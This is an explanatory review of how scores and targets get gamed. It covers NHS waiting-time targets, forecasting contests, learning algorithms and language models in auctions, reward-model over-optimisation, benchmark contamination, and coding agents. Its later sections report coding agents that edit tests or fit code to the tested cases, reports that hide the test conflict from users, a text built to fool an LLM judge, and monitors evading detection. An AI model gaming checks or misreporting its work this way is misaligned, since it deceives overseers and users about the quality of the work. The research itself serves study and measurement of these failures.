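National Health Service trusts run local hospitals or ambulances in England. From 2001 the British government gave each trust a rating of up to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on waiting-time targets, and managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found dramatic improvements in reported performance, but also several kinds of gaming.

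Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just outside, whereas faster crews would have shortened response times across the whole range. Investigators found that staff had altered some of the times. Services also decided for themselves which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category varied several-fold between them.

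Other trusts met their targets by neglecting what the government didn't measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. An eye hospital in Bristol shortened the wait for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. In emergency departments, where patients were supposed to wait no more than four hours, some managers brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured waiting times.

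These cases show that gaming occurred, but not that it accounted for most of the improvement. Auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found signs of deliberate misreporting at three, but nobody checked the figures systematically. Later researchers looked at places and outcomes that the targets did not cover. Carol Propper and co-authors found in 2008 that the share of patients facing long waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland, which had not adopted the regime. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) that the four-hour target shortened the waits of affected patients by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. They also found that the target distorted decisions, because doctors admitted more patients to hospital partly to meet the deadline. The fall in mortality is better evidence of real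 improvement than the shorter waits, because a hospital can adjust a recorded waiting time much more easily than a death.

Bevan and Hood proposed auditing the figures more thoroughly and making it harder for managers to predict what the government would measure and when. These changes would have made tricks like the extra staff less useful, but a trust could still neglect anything it was sure nobody would measure.

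### Forecasters who compete for places

Forecasting contests give entrants a similar reason to game the score, but there is much less evidence of how many do. Landgraf, who won the 2017 basketball contest, is a rare example of a forecaster who explained his strategy. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the contest also let each participant submit two sets of predictions. This made it easy to add variance. Suppose a participant thinks a game is a toss-up. An honest forecast of 0.5 scores 0.75 under the quadratic rule. If she forecasts 1 in one entry and 0 in the other, one of them is certain to score 1. If only her better entry counts, she has improved her chance of a prize without knowing any more about the game.

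Even small prizes can create this incentive. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world affairs, named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for them to attend a conference. Such a title could tempt entrants to exaggerate, but that doesn't show that they did.

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum examined twenty years of published forecasts of American economic growth. They argued that a firm selling forecasts gains publicity from being right when others are wrong, while a manufacturer's economist mainly needs to be accurate. Forecasters in industries that stood to gain most from publicity did depart further from the average forecast. This is better evidence than one winner's interview because it compares people with different incentives predicting the same thing. But bolder economists may have chosen to work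 for firms that valued publicity, and nobody recorded what the forecasters privately believed.

### Failures that cost the participant and failures that pay

Raising the stakes may make people more careful in a truthful mechanism but more dishonest when they have a target to meet. Hungarian applicants passed up the chance of a waiver more often when they were less likely to get one, and so had less to lose. Chicago teachers cheated more when higher scores brought a larger reward.

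Mistakes and gaming also affect other people differently. When a Hungarian applicant gave up a waiver that she would have received, somebody else got it. Shorrer and Sóvágó traced the immediate effects of 2,013 such mistakes and estimated that 663 people got into college because of them. Those who benefited were poorer on average than those who made the mistakes. Gaming a target is more likely to harm the people the measure was supposed to help, such as the patients in Bristol or a pupil who moves up a year without learning to read.

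All the rates above are probably too low, because the scholarship method can't detect an applicant who leaves out her favourite programme. In the Israeli telephone survey, 59 of 292 applicants said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they truly preferred it, and only 18 of those 59 had submitted a list that the method could catch. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, the published version of the study, also concludes that other kinds of misreporting are prevalent.

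Undetected gaming is even harder to estimate, because people who game a measure have a reason to hide it. Statistical methods look for patterns such as copied answers and times bunched just inside a deadline, so they catch clumsy gaming most easily. If a teacher corrects only two or three answers per pupil, the scores look much like those of a slightly better teacher's pupils. Supervised retests would expose the cheating only if the false gain were large enough to stand out from the normal variation in scores.

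## Simulations: learning algorithms and language models in truthful mechanisms

Software can avoid many of the mistakes that people make in truthful mechanisms, but the designer may still not get the outcome she expects. In a second-price auction, learning algorithms can bid almost as profitably as possible while the seller receives about half the price that truthful bids would produce. Language models from 2024 and early 2025 also make mistakes, often in the opposite direction to people's. Some newer models bid almost perfectly, although a change of wording can make even these bid worse.

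### Algorithms that learn how to bid

Most online advertisers tell a program what an advertising slot is worth to them, and the program bids for them in thousands or millions of auctions. These programs typically use a method called regret minimisation. An algorithm's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the same bid every time, using the bid that was best in hindsight. An algorithm minimises regret if its average regret per auction shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows.

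*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that a regret-minimising algorithm may not learn to bid its value in a second-price auction, even though no other bid ever earns more. In one simulation, two algorithms bid against each other millions of times for the same kind of item. The item was worth 1 to the stronger bidder and 0.5 to the weaker one, and neither algorithm could bid above its value. Both used multiplicative weights, the rule that Frongillo and colleagues used to pick the winner of a forecasting contest. Every possible bid starts with the same weight. After each auction, the algorithm calculates what each bid would have earned and gives more weight to the better ones, then draws its next bid at random in proportion to the weights.

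1. At first both algorithms bid almost at random. Sometimes the stronger one bids low, say 0.2. The weaker one would then have made a profit with any bid above 0.2, so it gives those bids more weight.
2. No bid ever earns the weaker algorithm more than 0.5 does, so it keeps bidding 0.5 at least some of the time. Whenever it does, the stronger algorithm would have lost with any lower bid and made a profit with any higher one. It therefore soon stops bidding below 0.5.
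3. From then on, the weaker algorithm loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn zero, so their weights stop changing. They still favour high bids slightly because of the early rounds, but the algorithm goes on bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5.
4. The stronger algorithm wins every auction and pays whatever the weaker one happened to bid, which is about 0.27 on average. If both had bid their values, it would have paid 0.5.

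The weaker algorithm has almost no regret, because after the early rounds no other bid up to its value would have won. Its low bids therefore reduce the seller's revenue but not the algorithm's own earnings.

This problem may be smaller in real advertising auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan expect less revenue to be lost where there are many advertisers whose values vary. The bidders in their simulation had fixed values, so the same one always won. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) reports that Feng and co-authors found in 2021 that similar algorithms learn to bid truthfully if each bidder gets a new random value every round. The weaker bidder in one round may then be the stronger one in the next, so every bid has some chance of affecting what its algorithm earns.

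Aggarwal and colleagues prove that the weaker algorithm learns to bid its value if it adjusts its weights fast enough compared with the stronger one. But if the two learn at the same rate, it never does. The same problem affects a broad class of truthful auctions that choose the winner without randomness.

### Misreporting to one's own algorithm

The low price gives the algorithms' owners a reason to lie. Suppose an item is worth 0.4 to one advertiser and 0.5 to her rival. If both report these values to their algorithms, hers always loses. If she reports 1 instead, her algorithm wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, so she gains about 0.13 each time. The seller loses revenue, and the item goes to the advertiser who values it less. Against a person who always bid 0.5, she would lose 0.1 per auction by exaggerating in the same way.

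She does best by exaggerating as much as possible. The higher the value she reports, the less often her algorithm bids below 0.5 in the early rounds, and the less her rival's algorithm gains by bidding high. But her rival could exaggerate too, and the algorithm with the higher reported value wins. Kolumbus and Nisan find many possible equilibria between the owners and no natural way to predict which one they would reach. A truthful report is the best choice in some of them, but it is no longer safe regardless of what the rival does.

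In a first-price auction the incentives are reversed. People should bid below their values, but an advertiser does best by telling her algorithm her true value. The stronger algorithm pays what it bids, so it gains by lowering its bid towards 0.5, the weaker algorithm's value. If it bids less than that, the weaker one can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if algorithms of this kind converge, the stronger one wins and pays about 0.5.

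That result covers the sale of a single item. In a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one of which attracts twice as many clicks as the other, owners again gain by misreporting. When both advertisers value a click equally and report honestly, the seller gets 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium that Kolumbus and Nisan found, one advertiser exaggerates her value as much as possible, the other understates hers somewhat, and the seller gets only 11%.

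### A truthful auction in which every bid matters

The weaker algorithm stops learning because truthful bidding is only weakly best, so other bids can earn just as much. For example, when the rival bids 0.8, bids of 0.1 and 0.5 earn the same. Aggarwal and colleagues propose mixing in an auction that is strictly truthful, meaning that any bid other than the bidder's true value earns less on average, whatever the rivals bid.

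A random sale has this property. The seller picks a bidder at random, draws a random price between 0 and 1, and sells the bidder the item at that price if her bid is at least that high. This sale is a form of the quadratic scoring rule, as is the benchmark that draws its confidence threshold at random. A chosen bidder who misreports her value loses, on average, half the square of the difference between her bid and her value.

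Suppose the seller holds such a sale in 1% of auctions and an ordinary second-price auction in the rest. A weaker bidder with a value of 0.5 earns about 0.00016 more per auction by bidding 0.5 than by bidding 0.25. This advantage keeps accumulating after she starts losing every ordinary auction, so her algorithm eventually learns to bid her value. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad class of regret-minimising algorithms at any learning rate, even if the random sales become rarer as the number of auctions grows. Each algorithm ends up bidding the value its owner reported, so the owners face something very close to an ordinary second-price auction, and their potential gain from misreporting shrinks to almost nothing.

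Random sales cost the seller money because they sometimes give the item to the weaker bidder or to nobody. More frequent random sales speed up learning but cost her more once the algorithms have learned. If she uses the same mixture throughout, her total shortfall compared with a truthful second-price auction grows at least as fast as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of auctions. Starting with a strictly truthful auction and later switching to the second-price auction reduces the growth to roughly √*T*. With sixteen times as many auctions, the first shortfall would be about eight times as large and the second about four times. She must fix the round of the switch in advance, because otherwise bidders could try to influence it.

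### Algorithms that pay each other

This repair assumes that the algorithms can only bid. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) let owners instruct their algorithms to pay other algorithms, depending on everyone's bids. They prove that a second-price auction can then leave the seller with no revenue.

In the example with values of 1 and 0.5 again, the stronger bidder's owner gives her algorithm two instructions. It must pay the weaker algorithm 0.01 whenever it bids 1 and the weaker algorithm bids zero, and a very large sum whenever it bids anything other than 1. Her algorithm quickly learns always to bid 1. The weaker algorithm then can't win at a profit. It earns 0.01 by bidding zero and nothing from any other losing bid, so it learns to bid zero. The price falls to zero and the stronger bidder keeps 0.99 per auction. The large penalty is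 there to stop the other owner from paying the stronger bidder's algorithm to bid less. Neither owner can then gain more than a tiny amount by changing her instructions.

Occasional random sales would not prevent this. In the 1% mixture above, the weaker bidder earns about 0.0006 more per auction by bidding 0.5 instead of zero, far less than the payment of 0.01.

Payments also undermine the first-price auction. If the stronger bidder's algorithm pays the weaker bidder 0.25 whenever that bidder bids zero, the stronger bidder earns about 0.56 per auction instead of 0.5, and the weaker one earns 0.25 instead of nothing. The seller's revenue falls from about 0.5 to less than 0.19. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium with payments leaves both bidders better off and the seller worse off than without payments.

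These results describe what owners could gain, assuming each owner knows the others' values and can commit to a payment rule. Regulators and courts already treat side payments between human bidders as collusion, but the rules for algorithms are less clear and harder to enforce.

### Language models as bidders

Learning algorithms find good bids by trial and error, but a language model can read the rules, so it could in principle work out the best bid before the first auction. In the September 2026 version of their study, Shah and colleagues tested five models in seven kinds of auction. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model. The prompt gave each bidder a value, or a noisy estimate of one, and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the average gap between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

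| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 59.5% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 14.8% |

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everybody, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of its value. The bidder with the highest estimate has usually overestimated, so a winner who didn't allow for this pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, played almost exactly as theory predicts when values were private, but not when they were common. The common-value figures are less reliable, because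 most are based on about 30 bids and the figures for humans come from reported profits.

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in the same kinds of auction as people do, but did not make the same errors. In one well-known experiment on second-price auctions, people bid above their value 67% of the time and below it 6% of the time. When the models missed the theoretical bid by more than 2%, GPT-4o bid too low 81% of the time and Gemini always did. Only Claude usually bid too high. With private values, Llama-3-8B, a small model, did worse in second-price auctions than in first-price ones, the reverse of the human pattern. With a common value, it did worse in first-price auctions, as people do. Shah and colleagues conclude that simulated bidders can help a designer guess which of two auctions people will find harder, but not the size or direction of people's errors. GPT-5-mini is a poor stand-in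 for people in private-value auctions because it makes almost no errors.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) asked four models for a short plan before each bid. The plans offer a clue to why the older models bid too low. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about equally often in first-price, second-price and third-price auctions (66%, 68% and 60% of the time), although it should have bid above its value in third-price auctions. It seems to have used a familiar strategy without adapting it to the payment rule.

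### Clocks, safety statements and extra reasoning

The four models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and their values ranged from $0 to $49. With sealed bids, Gemma bid $5.30 below its value on average, GPT-4o $3.30, Gemini $1.60 and Claude $0.50. With an ascending clock, the averages were $0.30, $0.50, $1.20 and $0.10, in the same order. The clock did not show when rivals dropped out, so the models did better without extra information about their competitors.

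For matching, Zhu and colleagues used deferred acceptance with four students and four schools with one place each. The prompt listed the schools in the student's true order of preference and mentioned which schools were popular. Reporting truthfully only required copying the list, but the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order on average, ranging from 1.0% for GPT-4o to 7.6% for Gemini.

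They also tried an obviously strategy-proof version of the match, which exists for some patterns of school priorities. In this version, a student is asked whether a particular school is her favourite among those left, and she gets the place if she says yes. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions and Claude made 16 in 194. These rates are per answer rather than per pair of schools, so they don't show whether this version works better than submitting a full list.

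Adding text to the prompt had large effects, in both directions, on the averages for the four models. Zhu and colleagues tried the planning prompts only in matching.

| What the prompt added | Pairs of schools in the wrong order | Average distance between bid and value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2% | $3.20 |
| The possible outcomes, laid out as a tree | 1.7% | $1.29 |
| A statement of why honesty is safe | 0.2% | $1.95 |
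| Advice to plan for one rejection | 7.8% | – |
| Advice to plan for two rejections | 5.1% | – |
| A question about what others will do | 5.1% | $3.93 |
| A question about what others expect | 9.1% | $3.87 |

The safety statement for matching said that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate". The one for the auction said that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what she pays. Prompts to think harder about the procedure or rivals mostly made the models perform worse, especially Gemma. Its error in matching rose from 2.6% to 12.7% when prompted to plan for one rejection, and to 14.3% when prompted to consider what others expected. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such prompts lead a model to strategise without helping it recognise that strategising is pointless. People who learned the steps of deferred acceptance made a similar error when they concluded that they should consider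 the other participants' rankings.

One prompt about rivals did help, reducing the average error from $3.16 to $2.13. The researchers told the models that all bidders were rational and knew this about one another, and asked whether there was a strategy they would all converge on. However, the evidence for the auction prompts is weaker than the averages suggest. The improvements from the tree and the safety statement are statistically significant when tested individually, but not after correcting for all twenty prompts that the researchers compared.

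The models' plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked, and a designer who relied on them would have chosen the wrong prompt. The researchers' keyword search found the argument from the auction's safety statement in none of the 600 plans that followed it, yet the bids improved. When another prompt asked models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids were hardly any closer to value.

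### More capable models

Zhu and colleagues chose the four models partly because they still made enough errors to study. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions. With the standard rules, these models' bids differed from their values by only 3 cents on average, so the clock-style descriptions, the tree and the safety statement could improve almost nothing. More than half of GPT-5's plans contained a formal argument that bidding one's value is best.

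But a change of wording could cause large errors. One version of the rules called the highest bid by anyone else a bidder's "price to win", and said the bidder would win at that price if it bid more. This resembles the menu description that gave people the best understanding of deferred acceptance. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding its exact value, but with the new wording its average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best strategy for a three-bidder first-price auction, bidding two thirds of one's value, but applied it to the wrong auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

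The second-price auction is a textbook example, so a model may bid correctly by reproducing an answer from its training data. Good results there are only weak evidence that it would find the best strategy in an unfamiliar mechanism. A model can also describe the best strategy and still fail to carry it out. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy but did not answer the question at each price, so it produced no usable bids.

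Skill at bidding can also be harmful, because a model that is better at finding the most profitable bid may also be better at judging when it would be profitable to collude with rivals to keep prices low. The language models in these tests bid alone and could not send messages or money to their rivals, so the results don't show whether capable models would collude if they could. Kolumbus and colleagues cite other experiments in which language models did collude.

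## Controlled experiments: what happens to a score under heavy optimisation

Experimenters can vary how hard a participant optimises a score and compare the result with a better measure of quality. In these experiments, a score usually stops tracking quality when optimisation produces answers unlike those used to build the score, or when the participant can fit its answers to the test or tamper with it. Researchers who repeatedly check their work against a withheld test set overfit to it much less than the worst-case theory allows.

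### A learned score that keeps rising while quality falls

Researchers would need people to judge an enormous number of answers to measure how far developers can safely optimise a language model against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using another model in place of human judges.

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, defined the true quality of every answer.
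2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as better.
3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the training process gradually changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

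best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* reflects how fast quality improves at first, and *β* how fast the improvement wears off. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method. On these curves, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point the proxy score continues to rise while the gold score falls. If the curves continued to hold, all the improvement would be gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n* and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

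Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2 for best-of-*n*. Choosing from 10 answers then improves the gold score by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and is still 1.16 with 60,000. The decline is slow because *d* grows very slowly with *n*.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies and more labels both improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

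Distance from the model's original behaviour is a poor basis for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain. At equal proxy scores the methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

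Gao and colleagues think the downturn occurs mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer. They did not test this explanation separately. Independent, bell-shaped errors cannot explain the downturn, because quality would still rise with the score, as it did for the company that tests job candidates.

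The paper also uses the formula, rather than an experiment, to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy *k* times along the way. If each stage covers a distance of *d*/*k* and follows the same curve, the total gain increases by *βd* log *k*.

### What later experiments changed

Developers have since adopted methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted them, with GPT-4's verdicts on the answers used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimisation persists across training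 methods and also when a developer only selects among finished answers.

The 2022 experiments left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score reached with each proxy rose roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, a function that grows by only about 40% as *M* increases from 600 to 300,000.

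Their theory explains why returns might diminish like this. Suppose the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.

1. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and reveal nothing about any others.
2. The best of 2*M* draws is on average at most *σ*√(2 log 2*M*) above the mean, so no use of the comparisons can gain more than that.
3. A language model that may diverge from its original behaviour by at most *K* can gain at most *σ*√(2*K*).

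The smaller limit applies, so a developer should let the allowed divergence *K* grow in proportion to log *M*. With a smaller *K* she wastes information, and with a larger one she risks optimising the proxy's errors.

The independence assumption cannot be strictly true of the experiment, because the proxies did well on prompts and answers they had never seen. The support for the formula therefore comes from how well it fits. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, log *M* explained 99.0%, and *M* itself explained 57%. The first two are too close to tell which fits better. The number of training prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train language models against their proxies.

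### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Machine-learning researchers spent years tuning image classifiers while checking their accuracy on the same few test sets, so they could easily have overfitted the classifiers to those sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and co-authors built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as possible. They found that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet photographs than on the original test set.

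These losses more likely came from slightly harder new photographs, and from classifiers coping badly with small natural differences, than from overfitting. If researchers had overfitted their classifiers to the old photographs, the highest scorers should have lost the most. Instead the ranking stayed almost the same, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with more than one extra point on the new one. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier experiment, had also found that the best classifiers increased their lead on new photographs.

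*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public leaderboard with the final ranking in each of 120 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The result covers many kinds of data and method, but it doesn't rule out overfitting in a particular contest.

A rough calculation shows why ordinary reuse does so little harm. The old ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs. If a classifier's true accuracy is 75%, luck moves its measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good classifiers would gain only about 0.6 points, even if their errors were unrelated. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same photographs, which makes the gain from luck even smaller.

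A participant can do more damage only by deliberately extracting the labels, as in the attack that combines random guesses by majority vote. Kaggle entrants have little reason to do this when the prizes depend on other test items, and many may in effect apply the Ladder to themselves, as Blum and Hardt suggested.

### Training on the test

The developers of those classifiers knew their scores but did not train on the test items. Language models learn from web text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated their own models to see what would happen. They had trained open French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters, selecting web pages for the quality of the writing. Another language model judged the text these models wrote to be better than that of comparable models, but on benchmarks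 the models scored lower than most of them.

The researchers then continued training on a mixture that included the benchmarks' test sets. Scores became competitive, but the models' writing became moderately worse. Even when test items made up 75% of the mixture, the models beat other open models by only a modest margin and did not reach near-perfect scores.

Scores were also competitive on benchmarks left out of this final stage, so good results on a second benchmark alone don't show that a model is uncontaminated. Godey and colleagues also found that the automatic filters developers use to select high-quality web text tend to rate leaked benchmark questions very highly. A developer who uses such a filter may increase contamination unintentionally.

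A developer can also prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions, by training it on similar exercises. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). On MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, newer language models had outscored older ones trained with similar computing power. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on relevant exercises, most of the newer models' advantage disappeared, which showed that much of the apparent progress had come from better preparation for these kinds of question.

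Equal preparation also seems to make rankings more consistent. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt reported in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) that model rankings from different benchmarks matched much more closely after each model had been trained for each benchmark. This does not prove that the new rankings are right, since the researchers had no independent measure of ability. The method also measures how good a model could become with training, which may matter less to someone who wants to use the model as it is.

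### A constant answer that beats real ones

Some benchmarks use a language model to judge open-ended answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and co-authors tested how far such a judge could go wrong. Their entry gave the same irrelevant text to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, it won 86.5% of the comparisons after an adjustment for length.

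The researchers designed the text to interfere with how the judge read the comparison, and it worked even though they had not used the benchmark's own instructions to design it. The assumption that participants can only report failed because the participant's answer could affect the grader directly. An answer that ignores the question is worthless, so the problem is clear without a second measure of quality.

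The experiment shows that a high win rate from an automatic judge need not reflect any ability. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a text, and anyone who read a few of the answers would notice the trick.

### Tests that a coding agent can see

Software tests are harder to fool with an irrelevant answer because they run the code and check what it does. Coding agents, programs in which a language model writes, runs and revises code, often have access to these tests while they work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data reader to an operating system. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The written specification required the features to work both separately and together.

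The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. For one agent, Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. Further rounds of search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Gaps tended to be larger for longer programs, although program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

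Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, and some agents did exploit the tests. One submitted 2,900 lines of code that had memorised the test inputs. But the gap measures only how much the visible score overstates quality and doesn't identify the cause. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. The agent may have been unable to make the features work together. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, which fits that explanation.

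### Coding tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity by changing tests to contradict the specification. In some tasks they changed one expected result, and in others they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. A program that followed the specification could not pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

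On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real software, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected result had been changed and in 54% when tests conflicted. With conflicting tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% of cases and o3 in 49%. On self-contained programming puzzles with one changed result, GPT-5 cheated in 2.9% of cases. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest.

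The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the puzzles. When the researchers told GPT-5 and o3 only to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, both cheated on more than 85% of puzzles with conflicting tests. With the full instructions, the rates were 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the software tasks with conflicting tests, the full instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting an agent stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

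Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also worsened performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance, but agents could still write code to fit the tested cases. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

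The agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, so difficulty does not seem to have driven the cheating. Zhong and colleagues also used language models to detect the cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software tasks, where they sometimes missed cheating that came with a plausible excuse.

The exact rates for software tasks may be inaccurate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark, dropped 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed result and 66 of the 348 with conflicting tests because the changes had broken the test files. The benchmark may have counted repairing a broken file as cheating, and other faults may have made a task impossible to pass even by cheating.

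### Newer models and a clearer instruction

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the same idea with newer models and 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts. The researchers added Gemini and Kimi after completing their preregistered comparison.

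| Model | Attempts that cheated | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Claude helped the researchers write the data-collection code, but whether an attempt counted as cheating depended on a mechanical check of the agents' files.

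In 97% of the cheating attempts, the model's written reasoning included a statement that the test contradicted the specification, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. But the instructions did not say which should take priority. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification came first and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have been a response to unclear instructions.

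That doesn't explain why so many reports omitted the conflict. Kimi usually told the user what it had done, so the user could correct the test. Gemini never clearly explained what it had done, and a user who saw only that all the tests had passed would have had no reason to look further.

A notice that a human would review every change reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi. It made no clear difference to DeepSeek, Qwen or Gemini. Across the five models in the registered comparison, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

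The models' answers about shortcuts poorly predicted their behaviour. Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 workplace dilemmas, such as whether to mark a failing test as skipped, and GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut.

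## Deployed systems: AI leaderboards and agent evaluations

Companies cite public leaderboard scores to advertise their AI models, and customers and journalists use the same scores to decide which model is best. Some developers have raised their scores by carefully choosing which version of a model to enter, and some models have raised theirs by cheating on the tasks. There is good evidence of both, but estimates of the effect on scores vary widely, partly because they depend on how the evaluator counts.

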